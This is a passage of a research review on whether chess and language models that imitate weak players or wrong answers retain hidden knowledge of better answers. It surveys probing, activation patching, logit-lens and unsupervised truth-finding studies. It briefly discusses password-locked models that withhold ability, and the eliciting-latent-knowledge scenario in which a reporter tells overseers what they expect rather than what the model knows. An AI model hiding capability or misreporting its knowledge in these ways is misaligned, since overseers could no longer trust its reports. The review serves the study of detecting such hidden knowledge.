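Chess-GPT therefore played below its ability when the moves so far suggested a weak player, and adding the skill vector, which contained no chess instruction, restored part of that ability. But like Maia-2, Chess-GPT had learned from both strong and weak players, so the vector may have worked by making it predict the strong players' moves instead.

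## Whether the knowledge comes from weak or from strong demonstrations

Maia-2, Maia-3 and Chess-GPT were all trained on games by strong players as well as weak ones. Predicting experts' moves requires much of what experts know, so a network could have learned it from the experts' games even if predicting novices never required it. Finding this knowledge when a model is set to imitate novices shows that it is still present in that setting, but not that training on novices alone would have produced it.

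The training loss shows why. Suppose a share *w* of the examples comes from strong players, and detecting some tactic would lower the loss by *s* on their moves and by *n* on weak players' moves. The average saving is

*ws* + (1 − *w*)*n*.

If weak players never react to the tactic, *n* is zero. If *s* is 0.1 nats and half the examples come from strong players, detecting the tactic saves an average of 0.05 nats, so training pushes the network to detect it. Once the network does, the loss puts little pressure on it to stop when the rating is low. The saving disappears only when *w* is zero, meaning that all the examples come from weak players.

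Maia-3 shows how thoroughly the two sources can mix. Monroe and colleagues resampled its training games so that every skill level was equally represented. They also built its rating input from two learned lists of numbers, one standing for a rating of 0 and the other for 5000. For a rating *k*, the input is

*e*(*k*) = γ*e*(weak) + (1 − γ)*e*(strong), where γ = (5000 − *k*)/5000.

At a rating of 700, the input is 86% weak and 14% strong, and at 2500 it is half weak and half strong. Every training game, whoever played it, adjusts both lists and the weights that process them, so no part of the network learned from novices alone.

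The claim that predicting mistakes requires the better move has to hold in weak-only training too, and networks like these can't test that.

### Separate networks for separate ratings

The first Maia comes closest to a proper test, because each of its nine networks learned only from games between players in a single rating band. Maia 1100's training games therefore contained no strong opponents who punished weak players' mistakes.

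McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg tested the networks on about 500,000 positions from each band, leaving out the first ten half-moves of each game and moves made in time trouble. Each network was most accurate close to its own band.

| Network | Band it predicted best | Accuracy on that band |
|---|---|---|
| Maia 1100 | 1200 | 50.8% |
| Maia 1300 | 1400 | 51.8% |
| Maia 1500 | 1700 | 52.2% |
| Maia 1700 | 1800 | 52.7% |
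| Maia 1900 | 1900 | 52.9% |

Most of the models were best at predicting the moves of players slightly above their own band. Averaging may explain this, if somewhat stronger players choose the majority's move more often. Stronger players may also just be easier to predict.

Maia 1100 and Maia 1900 still choose the same move 65% of the time, and Maia 1900 correctly predicts 46% of 1100-rated players' moves. A comparison of what the two networks encode would have to focus on positions where they disagree, because both may be relying on the same simple cues where they choose the same move.

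Comparing Maia-2 with Maia 1100 also gives a rough idea of how much expert games help in predicting weak players. Tang and colleagues divided their test players into three groups by rating. In the lowest group, Maia-2 predicted 51.7% of moves and Maia 1100 predicted 51.5%. In the highest group, the figures were 53.9% and 45.9%. Learning from all ratings, and from about fourteen times as many games, therefore improved predictions by only 0.2 percentage points for the weakest group, compared with 8 points for the strongest.

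This weakens Maia-2 as evidence that predicting mistakes requires knowing the better move, since much of its knowledge at low ratings could be a by-product of predicting experts. But the near-tie doesn't refute the claim, because Maia 1100 may have learned the same things from weak players' games. The percentages also count only each network's top choice, so they could miss improvements in the rest of the forecast.

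A more direct approach is to look inside networks that imitate players of different skill levels. *Identifying Concepts Used by Human-Like Neural Network Chess Engines* does this with methods developed for superhuman chess networks. The best-known work of that kind is *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero* (McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues, 2021), which probed a network that had learned by playing itself. In the networks that imitate people, probes could also detect concepts that human players use, and many of these became easier to detect as the imitated skill rose. Simple concepts were clearest in early layers, and complex ones emerged in later layers.

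What we can infer from this about weak-only training depends on how the networks were trained. The abstract describes them only as "trained to emulate human play across differing skill levels", which fits both separate networks for each skill level and a single network with a rating input.

If the networks were separate, the result favors the view that a predictor can learn players' mistakes without also learning stronger play. Networks that imitate weaker players would encode less, whereas Jiao and colleagues found almost no change when they lowered the rating given to Maia-2, a single network trained on players of mixed skill. We would expect this difference if Maia-2's knowledge came from its stronger players. If there was only one network, the result would be closer to Tang and colleagues' finding that Stockfish's evaluation is harder to read at low ratings, and it would not show what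 a network learns from weak players alone.

Even with separate networks, a gap between levels would be hard to interpret without further controls. Strong and weak players reach different positions, so a network might encode a concept less clearly because it rarely came up in training. A low score could also mean that the network had learned either a little about the concept or nothing, and only running the same probe on an untrained network would show which. It is also unclear from "many concepts" whether the rise was largest for the concepts that weak players ignore, as the second view predicts.

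### Whether a weak imitator looks ahead

Most of the facts researchers have probed for in these imitators are about the current board position. A network could encode all of them without looking ahead to the loss of the rook after the push to g6.

Chess networks can learn to look ahead, at least when they are trained on strong play. In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (2024), Jenner, Kapur and colleagues found evidence of this in the neural network of Leela Chess Zero, a leading engine. The engine normally combines the network with a search through continuations, but they studied the network without the search. They chose about 22,500 puzzles that it could solve and a weaker network couldn't. In one, White gives up a knight on g6, Black's pawn has to take it, and White's rook then gives checkmate on h4.

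The researchers used activation patching. They ran the network on a slightly altered board, copied its activations for one square into a run on the original board, and measured how much less likely the right move became. Patching the square where the third move would land, h4 in the example, had an unusually large effect. In layer 10, the average effect was enough to lower a probability of 50% to 13%. The most influential other square, excluding the altered square and the one where the first move lands, would have lowered it only to 37%.

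They also found an attention head that carries information from the third move's square back to the first move's square. Setting one number in that head to zero, out of about 1.5 million attention values in the network, lowered a 50% probability to 18% or less in more than a tenth of the puzzles. A probe predicted where the third move would land with 92% accuracy, compared with 15% on a randomly initialized copy of the network.

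Leela's network is in a way an imitation model, because it learned to predict the moves that an earlier version of Leela chose after searching. Since that version looked ahead, learning to look ahead helped the network predict its moves. Novices presumably look ahead much less. Litman cites research on human players in which planning depth increased with expertise. Look-ahead would therefore be less useful to a network learning to predict novices' moves, and it would not help at all in positions where none of them considers the opponent's reply.

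McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg found that adding an explicit search to Maia made its predictions 5 to 10 percentage points less accurate. Their search looked for winning moves, but a network might look ahead for another purpose, such as estimating whether a particular player would notice the refutation.

Jenner and colleagues' method is difficult to apply to a network that blunders, because they had to know which continuation to look for. They therefore used only puzzles that Leela solved. To study failures, Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, used the logit lens to find 8,648 "forgotten" puzzles, where the right move was Leela's first choice in a middle layer but not in the final output. When they repeated the look-ahead tests on these puzzles, the later moves of the right continuation were still present and still affected the output, though patching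 had somewhat smaller effects.

Most of the forgotten moves were sacrifices, and Leela usually replaced them with a quiet move. In 97% of cases, Leela estimated its winning chances as higher after the right move. Late layers seemed biased toward safe play, and steering against this bias recovered the right move in 71.7% of the puzzles.

Hidden knowledge of a better move would look like this. But Leela had been rewarded for finding those sacrifices, and its training target gave almost all the weight to the right move, so overriding that move was an error. In a model trained to imitate novices, the same override could correctly predict a novice's move. We don't know whether such a model would compute the right move at all.

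In a 2026 series of posts, Litman looked for how the smallest version of Maia-3, a network that imitates human chess players, finds knight forks. With the rating set to 2700, he used the logit lens and found that the forking move's score usually jumped at the attention step of layer 5. Removing one attention head from that layer stopped the fork from being the model's first choice in 62 of 100 positions. Removing any other head in the layer did this in at most 11.

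Litman concluded that the head plays a distinctive role in suppressing aimless knight moves. It had earlier looked like a fork detector, but forks by pawns didn't depend on it. The correction was useful because a network could contain this head without representing forks as such.

The posts describe how Maia-3 imitates very strong players. They also use forks that people had played, which probably leaves out many that are hard to find. To test a model of novices for hidden knowledge, one would want forks that novices missed. Finding a fork also requires fairly little look-ahead, because both attacks are visible once one imagines the knight on its new square.

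Litman's later study, which found that the computation shifts to deeper layers as the rating rises, also included puzzles of different lengths. The shift for the solution exceeded the shift for the best alternative move by 0.15 layers for checkmates in one move, 0.10 for checkmates in two and 0.12 for checkmates in three, and these differences were within the margin of error. If raising the rating mainly switched on look-ahead, we would expect larger shifts in longer puzzles. This crude measure gives no sign that the rating works that way.

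None of these studies examined a network trained only on weak players. There doesn't seem to be a published test of look-ahead in such a network.

### An experiment that could settle it

The obvious experiment is to train three identical networks, one on games between players rated below 1200, one on games from all ratings, and one on experts' games. All three would train on the same number of positions for the same number of steps. None would be trained to predict the result of the game, because results carry information about which positions are good. A second set of networks could also learn to predict results, to show how much that task contributes.

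The researchers would group the test tactics by how much players rated below 1200 respond to them. They would estimate this for each type of tactic, because most positions never recur. As before, the tactics that these players ignore provide the clearest test.

The test positions should come from both weak and expert games, with separate results for each. Otherwise, one network might do worse simply because the positions were unfamiliar.

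Researchers would then use probes to test for simple facts, such as which pieces are attacked, and for the later moves of the tactic. They would run the same probes on an untrained network to measure how much can be decoded from the board alone. When the better move appears only in a middle layer, they could repeat the tests that Sandmann and colleagues ran on forgotten puzzles.

They would also freeze each network and train a small new output layer to find the best move, as Jiao and colleagues did with Maia-2. It would be better to train one layer on all the tactics together than one layer per fact, so that it couldn't succeed by always favoring captures on a particular square. If *W*, *E* and *U* are the success rates of this layer on the weak-only network, the expert network and an untrained network, the weak-only network's share of the recoverable skill is

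(*W* − *U*) / (*E* − *U*).

Suppose the layer finds 20% of the ignored tactics on the untrained network and 70% on the expert one. If it finds 65% on the weak-only network, the share is 0.9, meaning that training on weak games alone provides nearly all of the expert network's gain over the untrained one. If it finds 22%, the share is 0.04. With enough training examples, the new layer could learn a good deal of chess by itself, so the researchers should plot the share against the number of examples and give most weight to the results with few examples.

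The three views predict different results for the new output layer.

| Training games | If predicting mistakes requires the better move | If a predictor can learn the mistakes alone | If imitators improve only by averaging |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 1200 | Finds tactics of every kind, including those that weak players ignore | Finds tactics that weak players respond to, but few of those they ignore | Adds little to what the original output gives at low temperature |
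| All ratings | Finds tactics of every kind | Finds tactics that players at any level respond to | Adds little to the original output at low temperature and a high rating |
| Experts | Finds tactics of every kind | Finds tactics that experts respond to | Adds little to the original output at low temperature |

The weak-only network is the main test. The expert network shows whether the design can learn these tactics at all. If it can't, a failure by the weak-only network would be uninformative. The all-ratings network shows whether adding strong players' games gives the network knowledge that can still be read from it at a novice setting. If it does, and the weak-only network lacks that knowledge, the Maia-2 results would be largely due to Maia-2's training data.

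The researchers should compare the weak-only and all-ratings networks' loss on weak players' moves at the same rating. Otherwise, someone who thinks that predicting mistakes requires encoding the better move could object that the weak-only network wasn't a good enough predictor. If the two networks predicted weak players equally well and only one encoded the ignored tactics, accurate prediction evidently wouldn't require encoding those tactics. The near-tie between Maia 1100 and Maia-2 suggests that such a match is achievable.

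A success by the weak-only network would also need checking, because the network might have learned a tactic from the opponent's replies, which depend on it, even though the player who misses it never reacts to it. Training another copy to predict only one side's moves, and testing it on tactics for that side, would reduce this problem. If the new output layer still found the missed tactics, general chess knowledge would be carrying over from positions that weak players do understand. That would support the idea that imitators of weak players can know more than they show, though it wouldn't prove that predicting each mistake required knowing the better move.

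Researchers could do part of this experiment with two existing networks, Maia 1100 and Maia 1900, which have the same design and learned from the same number of games. They could run the probes and train the new output layers without retraining either network. Both networks also learned to predict game results, and neither learned only from experts. But if Maia 1100 encoded a tactic as clearly as Maia 1900 does, even though the players it learned from ignore that tactic, the knowledge couldn't have come from strong players' games.

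## What language models retain when they imitate wrong answers

It's unclear whether chess networks like Maia 1100 can learn about better moves from weak games. The possible source of better knowledge is clearer when someone asks a language model for a wrong answer, because the model usually learned the right one in pretraining. This is the strong-first setting. The model might work out the right answer and then override it, or it might imitate someone who wouldn't work it out, and so not work it out either. Fine-tuning on wrong answers might also destroy the model's ability to work out right ones.

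### Teaching a wrong rule in the prompt

In *Overthinking the Truth*, Halawi, Denain and Steinhardt (2023) looked for the right answer inside models that were giving wrong ones. They gave each model a prompt with up to 40 labeled examples, then asked it to label a new text. The texts came from 14 datasets covering tasks such as judging sentiment, detecting hate speech and sorting news by topic. The 11 models had 410 million to 20 billion parameters.

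In the main version, every label in the examples was wrong in a consistent way. A prompt might label every sports story as business and every business story as science. After 40 such examples, GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters, was 28 percentage points less accurate than after 40 correct ones. On tasks with more than two classes, it also became about twice as likely to choose the specific wrong label the examples implied, so it had learned the mistake rather than just making more random errors.

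To predict these labels, a model has to recognize the right class in some form. If sports stories always get the label "business", it has to notice that a story is about sports. With three equally common classes, knowing the right class reduces the uncertainty about the next label from 1.10 nats to zero. Halawi and colleagues also tried random labels, which knowing the right class does not help predict. Accuracy also fell with these labels, by 15 points.

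### Reading the answer layer by layer

Halawi and colleagues then used the logit lens to read each model's answer after every layer. In the early layers, accuracy was similar whether the examples were right or wrong. In later layers, it kept rising with correct examples and fell with wrong ones. In GPT-J, this accuracy gap first reached half its final size between layers 13 and 14 on all but two datasets.

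If late layers cause the wrong answers, removing them should improve accuracy. The table gives the average accuracy on the 14 datasets when the researchers switched off every layer after layer 16 in GPT-J, 30 in GPT2-XL and 32 in GPT-NeoX.

| Model | Wrong examples, full model | Wrong examples, late layers off | Correct examples, full model | Correct examples, late layers off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
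| GPT2-XL | 42.0% | 44.6% | 54.2% | 53.7% |
| GPT-J | 37.4% | 47.7% | 65.5% | 64.0% |
| GPT-NeoX | 45.2% | 46.1% | 61.7% | 62.2% |

GPT-J recovers about 37% of the accuracy it had lost. The gain for GPT-NeoX is smaller than the standard error. At layer 16, GPT-J is already 16 points less accurate with wrong examples than with correct ones, so even in this model, the middle layers don't fully preserve the right answer.

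Stopping early also helped with random labels. This result is more interesting for hidden knowledge, because the model worked out the right class even though the labels it had to predict didn't depend on it. But a prompt doesn't change the weights, so no training had taught the model to stop working out the class.

The middle layers may not have picked up the prompt's new labeling scheme yet. Halawi and colleagues tested this by replacing "Positive" and "Negative" with "A" and "B" in a sentiment task. The middle layers' answers were then no better than chance, so their accuracy in the original version came from the model's prior knowledge of the ordinary labels. Stopping at the critical layer also improved accuracy on most datasets when the examples were correct, so some of the benefit may be unrelated to imitating mistakes.

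### The heads that copy false answers

When the prompt contained wrong examples, switching off only GPT-J's late attention heads raised accuracy to 47.6%, almost as high as switching off the late layers completely. Switching off only the feed-forward blocks in those layers raised it to just 38.0%. The researchers therefore looked for individual attention heads that copy false labels.

Halawi and colleagues found these heads with a toy task in which, for example, the prompt labels vegetables as "sport". When the model reaches "beet", one of these heads attends to the word "sport" after "tomato", "garlic" and "kale", and makes "sport" a more likely answer. The researchers picked the five heads in GPT-J that attended most strongly to such labels, about 1% of the total. On the toy task, these heads raised the false label's score by 6.5 more than the right label's, while randomly chosen heads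 favored neither. Removing the five closed an average of 38.9% of the accuracy gap on the 14 real datasets and had little effect when the examples were correct. Removing five random heads barely helped.

Switching off five heads can't teach a model to judge sentiment, so the lost accuracy was recoverable. The heads seem to use the right classification to produce the wrong answer. To copy the label from "tomato" and not from an animal, the network has to represent that a beet is in the same class as a tomato. This fits the view that predicting mistakes requires knowing the right answer, but the researchers designed a mistake that depends entirely on the right class.

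### When one example disagrees

A model can hold a right answer alongside a wrong one even when the right answer didn't come from pretraining. Jiao, Wang and Hu (2026), in *Understanding the Dynamics of Demonstration Conflict in In-Context Learning*, used tasks that models can do only with examples in the prompt. In one, the model sees equations such as 4 ? 2 = 6 and has to infer that the question mark means addition. The researchers then changed one example to follow a different rule, such as multiplication.

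Across four models, this single change lowered accuracy by an average of 16 percentage points, and by up to 58. It still lowered accuracy when seven of the eight examples correctly used addition, so the models were not averaging the examples. In Qwen3-4B, when the change turned a right answer into a wrong one, the new answer followed the bad example's rule 81% of the time.

Probes could read both rules from the early and middle layers. But the logit lens showed almost no confidence in either rule until late in the network, where the right one reached 39% and the wrong one 22%. So in this task, the model doesn't settle on the right answer and later overwrite it. Switching off the heads that seemed most responsible for the errors improved accuracy by at most 11% in relative terms, much less than in GPT-J. Methods that search a model's activations for truth without labeled answers would have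 to handle both patterns.

### Simulated pupils who score too well

Developers also prompt models with descriptions of weak demonstrators to imitate. Balog and Bakken (2026), in *"Act Like a 5th Grader" is Not Enough*, compared simulated pupils with 2,359 real pupils in Norway, who gave more than 71,000 answers to reading-comprehension questions. They prompted the model to answer as a typical 10- or 11-year-old would and added that the pupil might not always be right.

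On a scale where 1 means every answer is correct, the real pupils averaged 0.687 and the six models scored between 0.956 and 0.985. Balog and Bakken also measured how far the spread of individual scores was from that of real pupils, where 0 means identical. A second group of real pupils scored 0.006, random guessing scored 0.518, and the models scored between 0.634 and 0.773. More capable models did worse, with GPT-5.4 further from the pupils than GPT-4o-mini.

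The averaging effect may again explain part of this. Real pupils were right more than two-thirds of the time, so a model that always gave the most common answer, following a literal reading of "typical", would probably score far above the average pupil, even if it could predict exactly where pupils go wrong.

The models may also be bad at predicting mistakes. *Simulated Students in Tutoring Dialogues* (Scarlatos, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tested how well models predict what a pupil will write next in real online math tutoring conversations. When the pupil made an error, GPT-4.1 made the same one 2.2% of the time. A much smaller Llama model fine-tuned on such conversations did so 6.6% of the time. Even when given a summary of how the pupil behaved in the same conversation, GPT-4.1 matched only 18.7% of the errors.

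In chess, *StudentSim* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) similarly found that GPT-5.4 predicted 23% of individual players' moves, compared with 45% for Maia-2 and 51% for models trained on each player's own records. A model's failure to reproduce a student's mistake therefore shows its knowledge only when it gives the right answer instead. If it makes a different mistake, it may just not know how that student thinks.

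Models can produce believable errors when they don't have to match a particular student. In *Simulating Students' Java Programming Errors with Large Language Models*, experts compared 401 real and synthetic errors without knowing which were which, and the study concluded that the two kinds were functionally indistinguishable. Writing an error that some student might make is easier than predicting the one a particular student will make.

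### Pupils who give up their mistakes too easily

Suppose a pupil always subtracts the smaller digit from the larger one, and so gets 63 for 82 − 25. The pupil might get to 57 if a teacher explains borrowing, but probably won't if the teacher only says "that's wrong". *Simulating Students or Sycophantic Problem Solving?* (Do, Sonkar and Sachan, 2026) tested whether simulated pupils also respond differently to these two kinds of feedback.

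They told each model that it was a student who had given a particular wrong answer, then gave it one of three kinds of feedback. Their *selective flip score* is

*F*(right misconception) − ½[*F*(other misconception) + *F*(no explanation)],

where *F* is how often the model switches to the correct answer. A pupil who changes only when the teacher addresses the actual misconception scores 1, and one who responds equally to everything scores 0. These are some of the results on arithmetic problems:

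| Model | Feedback on the right misconception | Feedback on another misconception | Only told the answer is wrong | Selective flip score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1, 8B | 73% | 68% | 59% | 0.09 |
| Llama 3.3, 70B | 91% | 89% | 73% | 0.10 |
| Qwen3, 4B | 94% | 93% | 92% | 0.01 |
| GPT-OSS, 120B | 96% | 94% | 93% | 0.02 |

The column for uninformative feedback is good evidence that the models retained knowledge of how to subtract. After being told that 63 is wrong, most of them nearly always produced the right answer. That feedback rules out one number and doesn't explain how to subtract, so it was too small an intervention to have taught them.

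It is less clear that the models ever held the misconception. The prompt gave them the wrong answer without the reasoning behind it, so they had to guess why the student thought 63. Do and colleagues therefore had models explain the wrong answer before receiving feedback. Several of the stronger models gave coherent explanations that matched the misconception, then dropped the misconception just as readily. They could describe the faulty reasoning, but that reasoning didn't constrain what they did next.

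More capable models were less selective overall. This is partly because of how selectivity is measured. If a model corrects itself 95% of the time after uninformative feedback, helpful feedback can raise that rate by at most 5 percentage points.

Fine-tuning on examples of selective behavior raised Qwen3-4B's score on these problems by 0.555. The trained model kept its mistake much more often after irrelevant feedback but still usually corrected it after relevant feedback. It had kept the ability to find the right answer and learned when to show it, much as a password-locked model does.

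### Whether a model can stop knowing

Yuan, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Valid Student Simulation with Large Language Models*, use the term *competence paradox* for the problem that arises when developers ask a broadly capable model to behave like a learner who knows only part of the subject. They argue that a model can't "unknow" a method it has learned, so expert knowledge keeps shaping its answers even when it plays a novice. They propose specifying what the simulated learner knows, which misconceptions cause its errors, and how instruction changes them. The paper is conceptual and reports no experiments.

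A detailed specification of what a pupil knows doesn't by itself stop a model from showing too much knowledge. Xu, Beigman Klebanov and Mikeska (2026), in *Too Smart for Its Own Good?*, studied simulated pupils with explicit lists of what they knew and got wrong. They took moments when a pupil played by GPT-5.3-chat had shown too much knowledge and asked the model the teacher's question again. On subtraction problems, it violated the pupil's profile 61.7% of the time when it saw the question alone, and 70.0% to 90.0% of the time when it also saw the preceding conversation.

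More capable models generally kept to the profile better, whereas Balog and Bakken found that more capable models imitated pupils worse. The prompts may explain the difference. Stronger models are better at following a precise list of misconceptions, but a vague request to act like a fifth-grader gives them few specifics to follow. Xu and colleagues also chose cases that GPT-5.3-chat had already failed, which gave the other models an advantage over it.

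Balog and Bakken got more realistic results by withholding information. Their simulator first picks a limited number of statements from a text, then answers from those statements without seeing the text again. This works for reading comprehension, where the answer is in the text, but it's hard to see how to hide subtraction from a model this way.

Fine-tuning can change at least a model's behavior in ways that prompting can't. In *Misconception Acquisition Dynamics in Large Language Models*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026) first trained three models to solve at least 90% of a set of algebra problems. They then trained them on worked solutions containing a single misconception. One misconception turns 3(2*x* + 1) into 2*x* + 3, which gives 6 instead of 2 as the solution to 3(2*x* + 1) = 15. As the models learned the mistake, they got worse at solving problems correctly, including types of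 problem to which the mistake doesn't apply.

Mixing in correct solutions, sometimes only a quarter as many as the faulty ones, largely restored accuracy on those other problems. Training on ten misconceptions at once did no damage, and accuracy rose from 93% to 98% when the researchers asked for correct solutions. They suggest that training on many kinds of error helps a model tell right from wrong reasoning.

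These results count against the strong version of the claim that models can't lose knowledge. But Liu and colleagues measured only outputs, so the models may have retained the skill without showing it. The correct solutions in the training mix don't settle this, because they may have prevented the loss rather than reversed it. A better test would train a model on the misconception alone, then measure how few correct solutions it takes to restore the skill.

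### Whether the right answer comes first

The algebra mistake also shows how a model could predict an error without finding the right answer, 2. To get 6, it only needs to carry out one faulty step and then solve the rest normally. When Liu and colleagues trained models on final answers without the steps, the models reproduced the misconceptions less than 30% of the time, even after 1,600 examples. They seem to have needed the faulty steps in their training data, which fits the view that a predictor can learn systematic mistakes by copying the process behind them.

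Kavuri, Elenjical and Varma (2026), in *Anticipating Errors Before Generation*, probed six models with 2 to 9 billion parameters as the models read math questions. Given a question and a wrong answer, the probes correctly identified which of 23 misconceptions lay behind the answer in 41% to 47% of cases. Always guessing the most common misconception would be right in 9.6%. The misconception became readable 28% to 53% of the way through the network, earlier than whether an answer was correct, which became readable only 57% to 96% of the way through.

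We might expect the opposite order if models had to work out the right answer before they could anticipate the wrong one. But the probes did almost as well from the question alone, so they may partly have picked up what kind of question it was. Questions about solving equations tend to produce certain mistakes, and the prompt named the topic. The probes also had trouble detecting correctness at any depth, scoring 74% to 79% when calling every answer wrong would score 75%. Finally, the models weren't imitating pupils, and the order might change when they do.

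### Why this doesn't settle the weak-only case

Suppose someone trained a network from scratch on the work of pupils who always subtract the smaller digit from the larger in each column. For 82 − 25, it would answer 63 instead of 57. If a teacher then said "that's wrong", the network couldn't fall back on correct subtraction learned in pretraining, because it had no pretraining. It might have worked out borrowing on its own, as the first view predicts, or learned only the faulty rule.

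GPT-5.4 and the other models that fail to imitate a child's mistakes had already been trained on a huge amount of correct arithmetic. As with Maia-2, their knowledge could have come from strong demonstrators, so we would expect them to answer correctly at times even if a predictor can learn mistakes without learning the correct answers.

A convincing performance wouldn't show ignorance either. A model with the same knowledge could simply be better at following the pupil's profile.

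### Buggy code

Programmers who publish buggy code are another kind of weak demonstrator. Halawi and colleagues cite earlier findings that Codex, an OpenAI coding model, was more likely to write vulnerable code when the prompt already contained some. *LLMs are Bug Replicators* (2025) tested models on completing bug-prone code. The models were about as likely to write buggy code as correct code, and 44.44% of their bugs were identical to the one in the original code before someone fixed it.

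An exact match suggests the models may have memorized some of these bugs. If so, they didn't need to work out the correct line to reproduce the wrong one. But the fixed version may have been in their training data too, so they could have learned both.

There is some evidence that models recognize bugs. In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) used sparse autoencoders to find features in Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet, including one that responds to code errors in different programming languages but not to typos in ordinary text. Recognizing bugs would help a model predict text, since an error message or a correction often follows a bug. However, recognizing that a line is wrong is easier than knowing what it should be.

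*Mechanistic Interpretability of Code Correctness in LLMs via Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) found a similar difference in Google's Gemma-2. The study used sparse autoencoders to look for directions in the model's activations that indicate whether its code is correct. These directions detected incorrect code fairly well, with an F1 score of 0.821 (1 would mean finding every error without false alarms), but scored only 0.504 at detecting correct code. They still worked after Gemma-2 was trained as a chat model, even though the autoencoders were trained only on the base model.

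Steering fixed 4.04% of the errors but broke 14.66% of the correct programs. Steering every program would therefore fix more than it broke only if more than 78% of them were wrong to begin with. Using the error signal to decide when to steer could avoid much of the damage, but about 96% of the errors would remain. Gemma-2 may not have known how to write some of those programs, in which case there was no better answer to recover.

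## When information found by a probe counts as knowledge

A probe that separates right answers from wrong ones may be detecting what the model knows, or it may be detecting how the model expects a person to judge each answer. These differ whenever the person is wrong. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) illustrates this with an AI that guards a diamond in a vault. The AI predicts what the vault's camera will show after any sequence of actions, and people pick the actions whose predicted footage looks good. If a thief swaps the diamond for a convincing fake, the footage still looks good. But if the AI predicts this footage because it has worked out that the thief will leave a fake, it seems to know that the diamond will be gone.

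Christiano and colleagues want to train an extra part of the model, the reporter, to answer questions such as whether the diamond is still there. The reporter can use everything the predictor has worked out. People supply the training answers, so they have to stick to scenes they understand. This training could produce either of two reporters. A *direct translator* puts the predictor's own picture of the situation into human terms. A *human simulator* works out what a person would conclude from the footage. When there is a convincing fake, the direct translator reports that the diamond is gone, while the human simulator reports that it is still there.

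If all the training answers are correct, both reporters give the same answers and have the same loss, so training doesn't favor either. If the labelers make mistakes, the human simulator has a lower loss. Suppose labelers always miss one kind of tampering, which appears in 5% of the examples. The human simulator predicts every label, so its loss is zero. The direct translator disagrees with 5% of the labels. Even if it assigns 95% probability to its own answers, its average loss is 0.20 nats.

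A reporter trained this way is an imitation model whose demonstrator is the labeler. Better labels help only up to a point. Someone who plans the tampering can label it correctly even when it would fool an onlooker, but a reporter could match those labels too by simulating a more thorough onlooker. ARC, the research center that published the report, describes the core difficulty as learning to map between an AI's model of the world and a human's.

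Christiano and colleagues also suggest when we can say that a model knows its answer is wrong. The clearest case is a model that correctly predicts an event's visible consequences while reporting that the event did not happen. A chess model would be such a case if it predicted that White's queen would take the rook after the pawn push to g6, but reported that the rook was safe.

### Searching for truth without labels

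Labels can contain human mistakes, so Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022) tried to do without labels in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*. Their method, contrast-consistent search, relies on the fact that a statement and its negation can't both be true.

They turn each yes-or-no question into a pair of texts, such as "Are cats mammals? Yes" and "Are cats mammals? No". Call these *x*⁺ and *x*⁻. The model reads both, and the researchers record its activations. They then subtract the average "Yes" activations from every "Yes" text and the average "No" activations from every "No" text, so that a probe can't succeed by detecting the last word. Finally, they fit a linear probe that gives each text a probability *p* of being true. It minimizes the sum of two losses, averaged over all the pairs:

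consistency loss = [*p*(*x*⁺) − (1 − *p*(*x*⁻))]²

confidence loss = min{*p*(*x*⁺), *p*(*x*⁻)}²

The consistency loss is zero when the two probabilities add up to 1. A probe that always gives 0.5 would achieve this, but its confidence loss would be 0.25. If the probe gives 0.9 to "Yes" and 0.2 to "No", the consistency loss is 0.01 and the confidence loss is 0.04. The probe's answer to the question is the average of *p*(*x*⁺) and 1 − *p*(*x*⁻), which in this case is 0.85 for "Yes".

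The losses don't determine which side of the probe means "true", since swapping the two sides leaves the losses low. Burns and colleagues chose whichever reading was more accurate on the test set, so they did use the right answers for that one choice.

Across five models and ten datasets, the method answered 71.2% of questions correctly. The models' own answers were right 62.8% of the time, or 67.2% after the researchers corrected for a bias towards one answer. A probe trained on the right answers scored 83.7%.

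They also put wrongly answered questions at the start of the prompt to see whether models would imitate the mistakes. Most models resisted this, but UnifiedQA's accuracy fell from 80.4% to 70.9%, while the probe's accuracy on the same model rose from 82.1% to 83.8%. We would expect this if UnifiedQA kept the right answers while imitating wrong ones, although the evidence comes from only one model.

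### Other features that pass the same test

The method assumes that few features besides truth are consistent in this way. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, prove that any yes-or-no property of the questions can satisfy the two losses perfectly. Take whether a question has an even number of words, and let *h* be 1 if it does and 0 if it doesn't. Now set *p*(*x*⁺) = *h* and *p*(*x*⁻) = 1 − *h*. The consistency loss is

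[*h* − (1 − (1 − *h*))]² = 0,

and the confidence loss is also zero because one of the two probabilities is always 0. This probe has a perfect score and counts words.

Their other theorem covers probes that give probabilities other than 0 and 1. If you flip both of a probe's probabilities on any set of questions, so that 0.9 and 0.2 become 0.1 and 0.8, the consistency loss is still 0.01. If the confidence term is corrected to treat high and low probabilities alike, the total loss doesn't change either. You can therefore turn any probe into a probe for any other property without changing the total loss.

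The theorems show that such probes exist, but not that training will find them or that a linear probe can express them. Farquhar and colleagues therefore tested what the method finds in practice, mostly on Chinchilla, a language model with 70 billion parameters. In one experiment, they added either "Banana" or "Shed" at random to the end of each movie review. The probes' accuracy at telling positive reviews from negative ones fell to 50%, and many probes had learned to detect the added word perfectly.

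In a more realistic version, the prompt gave the opinion of a character called Alice, such as "Alice thinks it is positive." The probes then predicted Alice's opinion instead of the review's sentiment. In a third experiment, the model sorted texts by topic after reading examples in which Alice always gave wrong answers about companies because she dislikes capitalism. Although the prompt didn't include Alice's answer for the new text, almost half of the contrast-consistent probes gave her wrong answer for companies, while staying accurate on other topics. The probes differed only in their random starting weights.

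Probes trained on the right answers worked well in all these experiments, so the activations still contained the truth about the reviews. Searching without labels found something more prominent instead. *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) similarly notes that subtracting the averages removes the most prominent difference between the paired texts, which is in their endings, but the next most prominent difference may not be knowledge.

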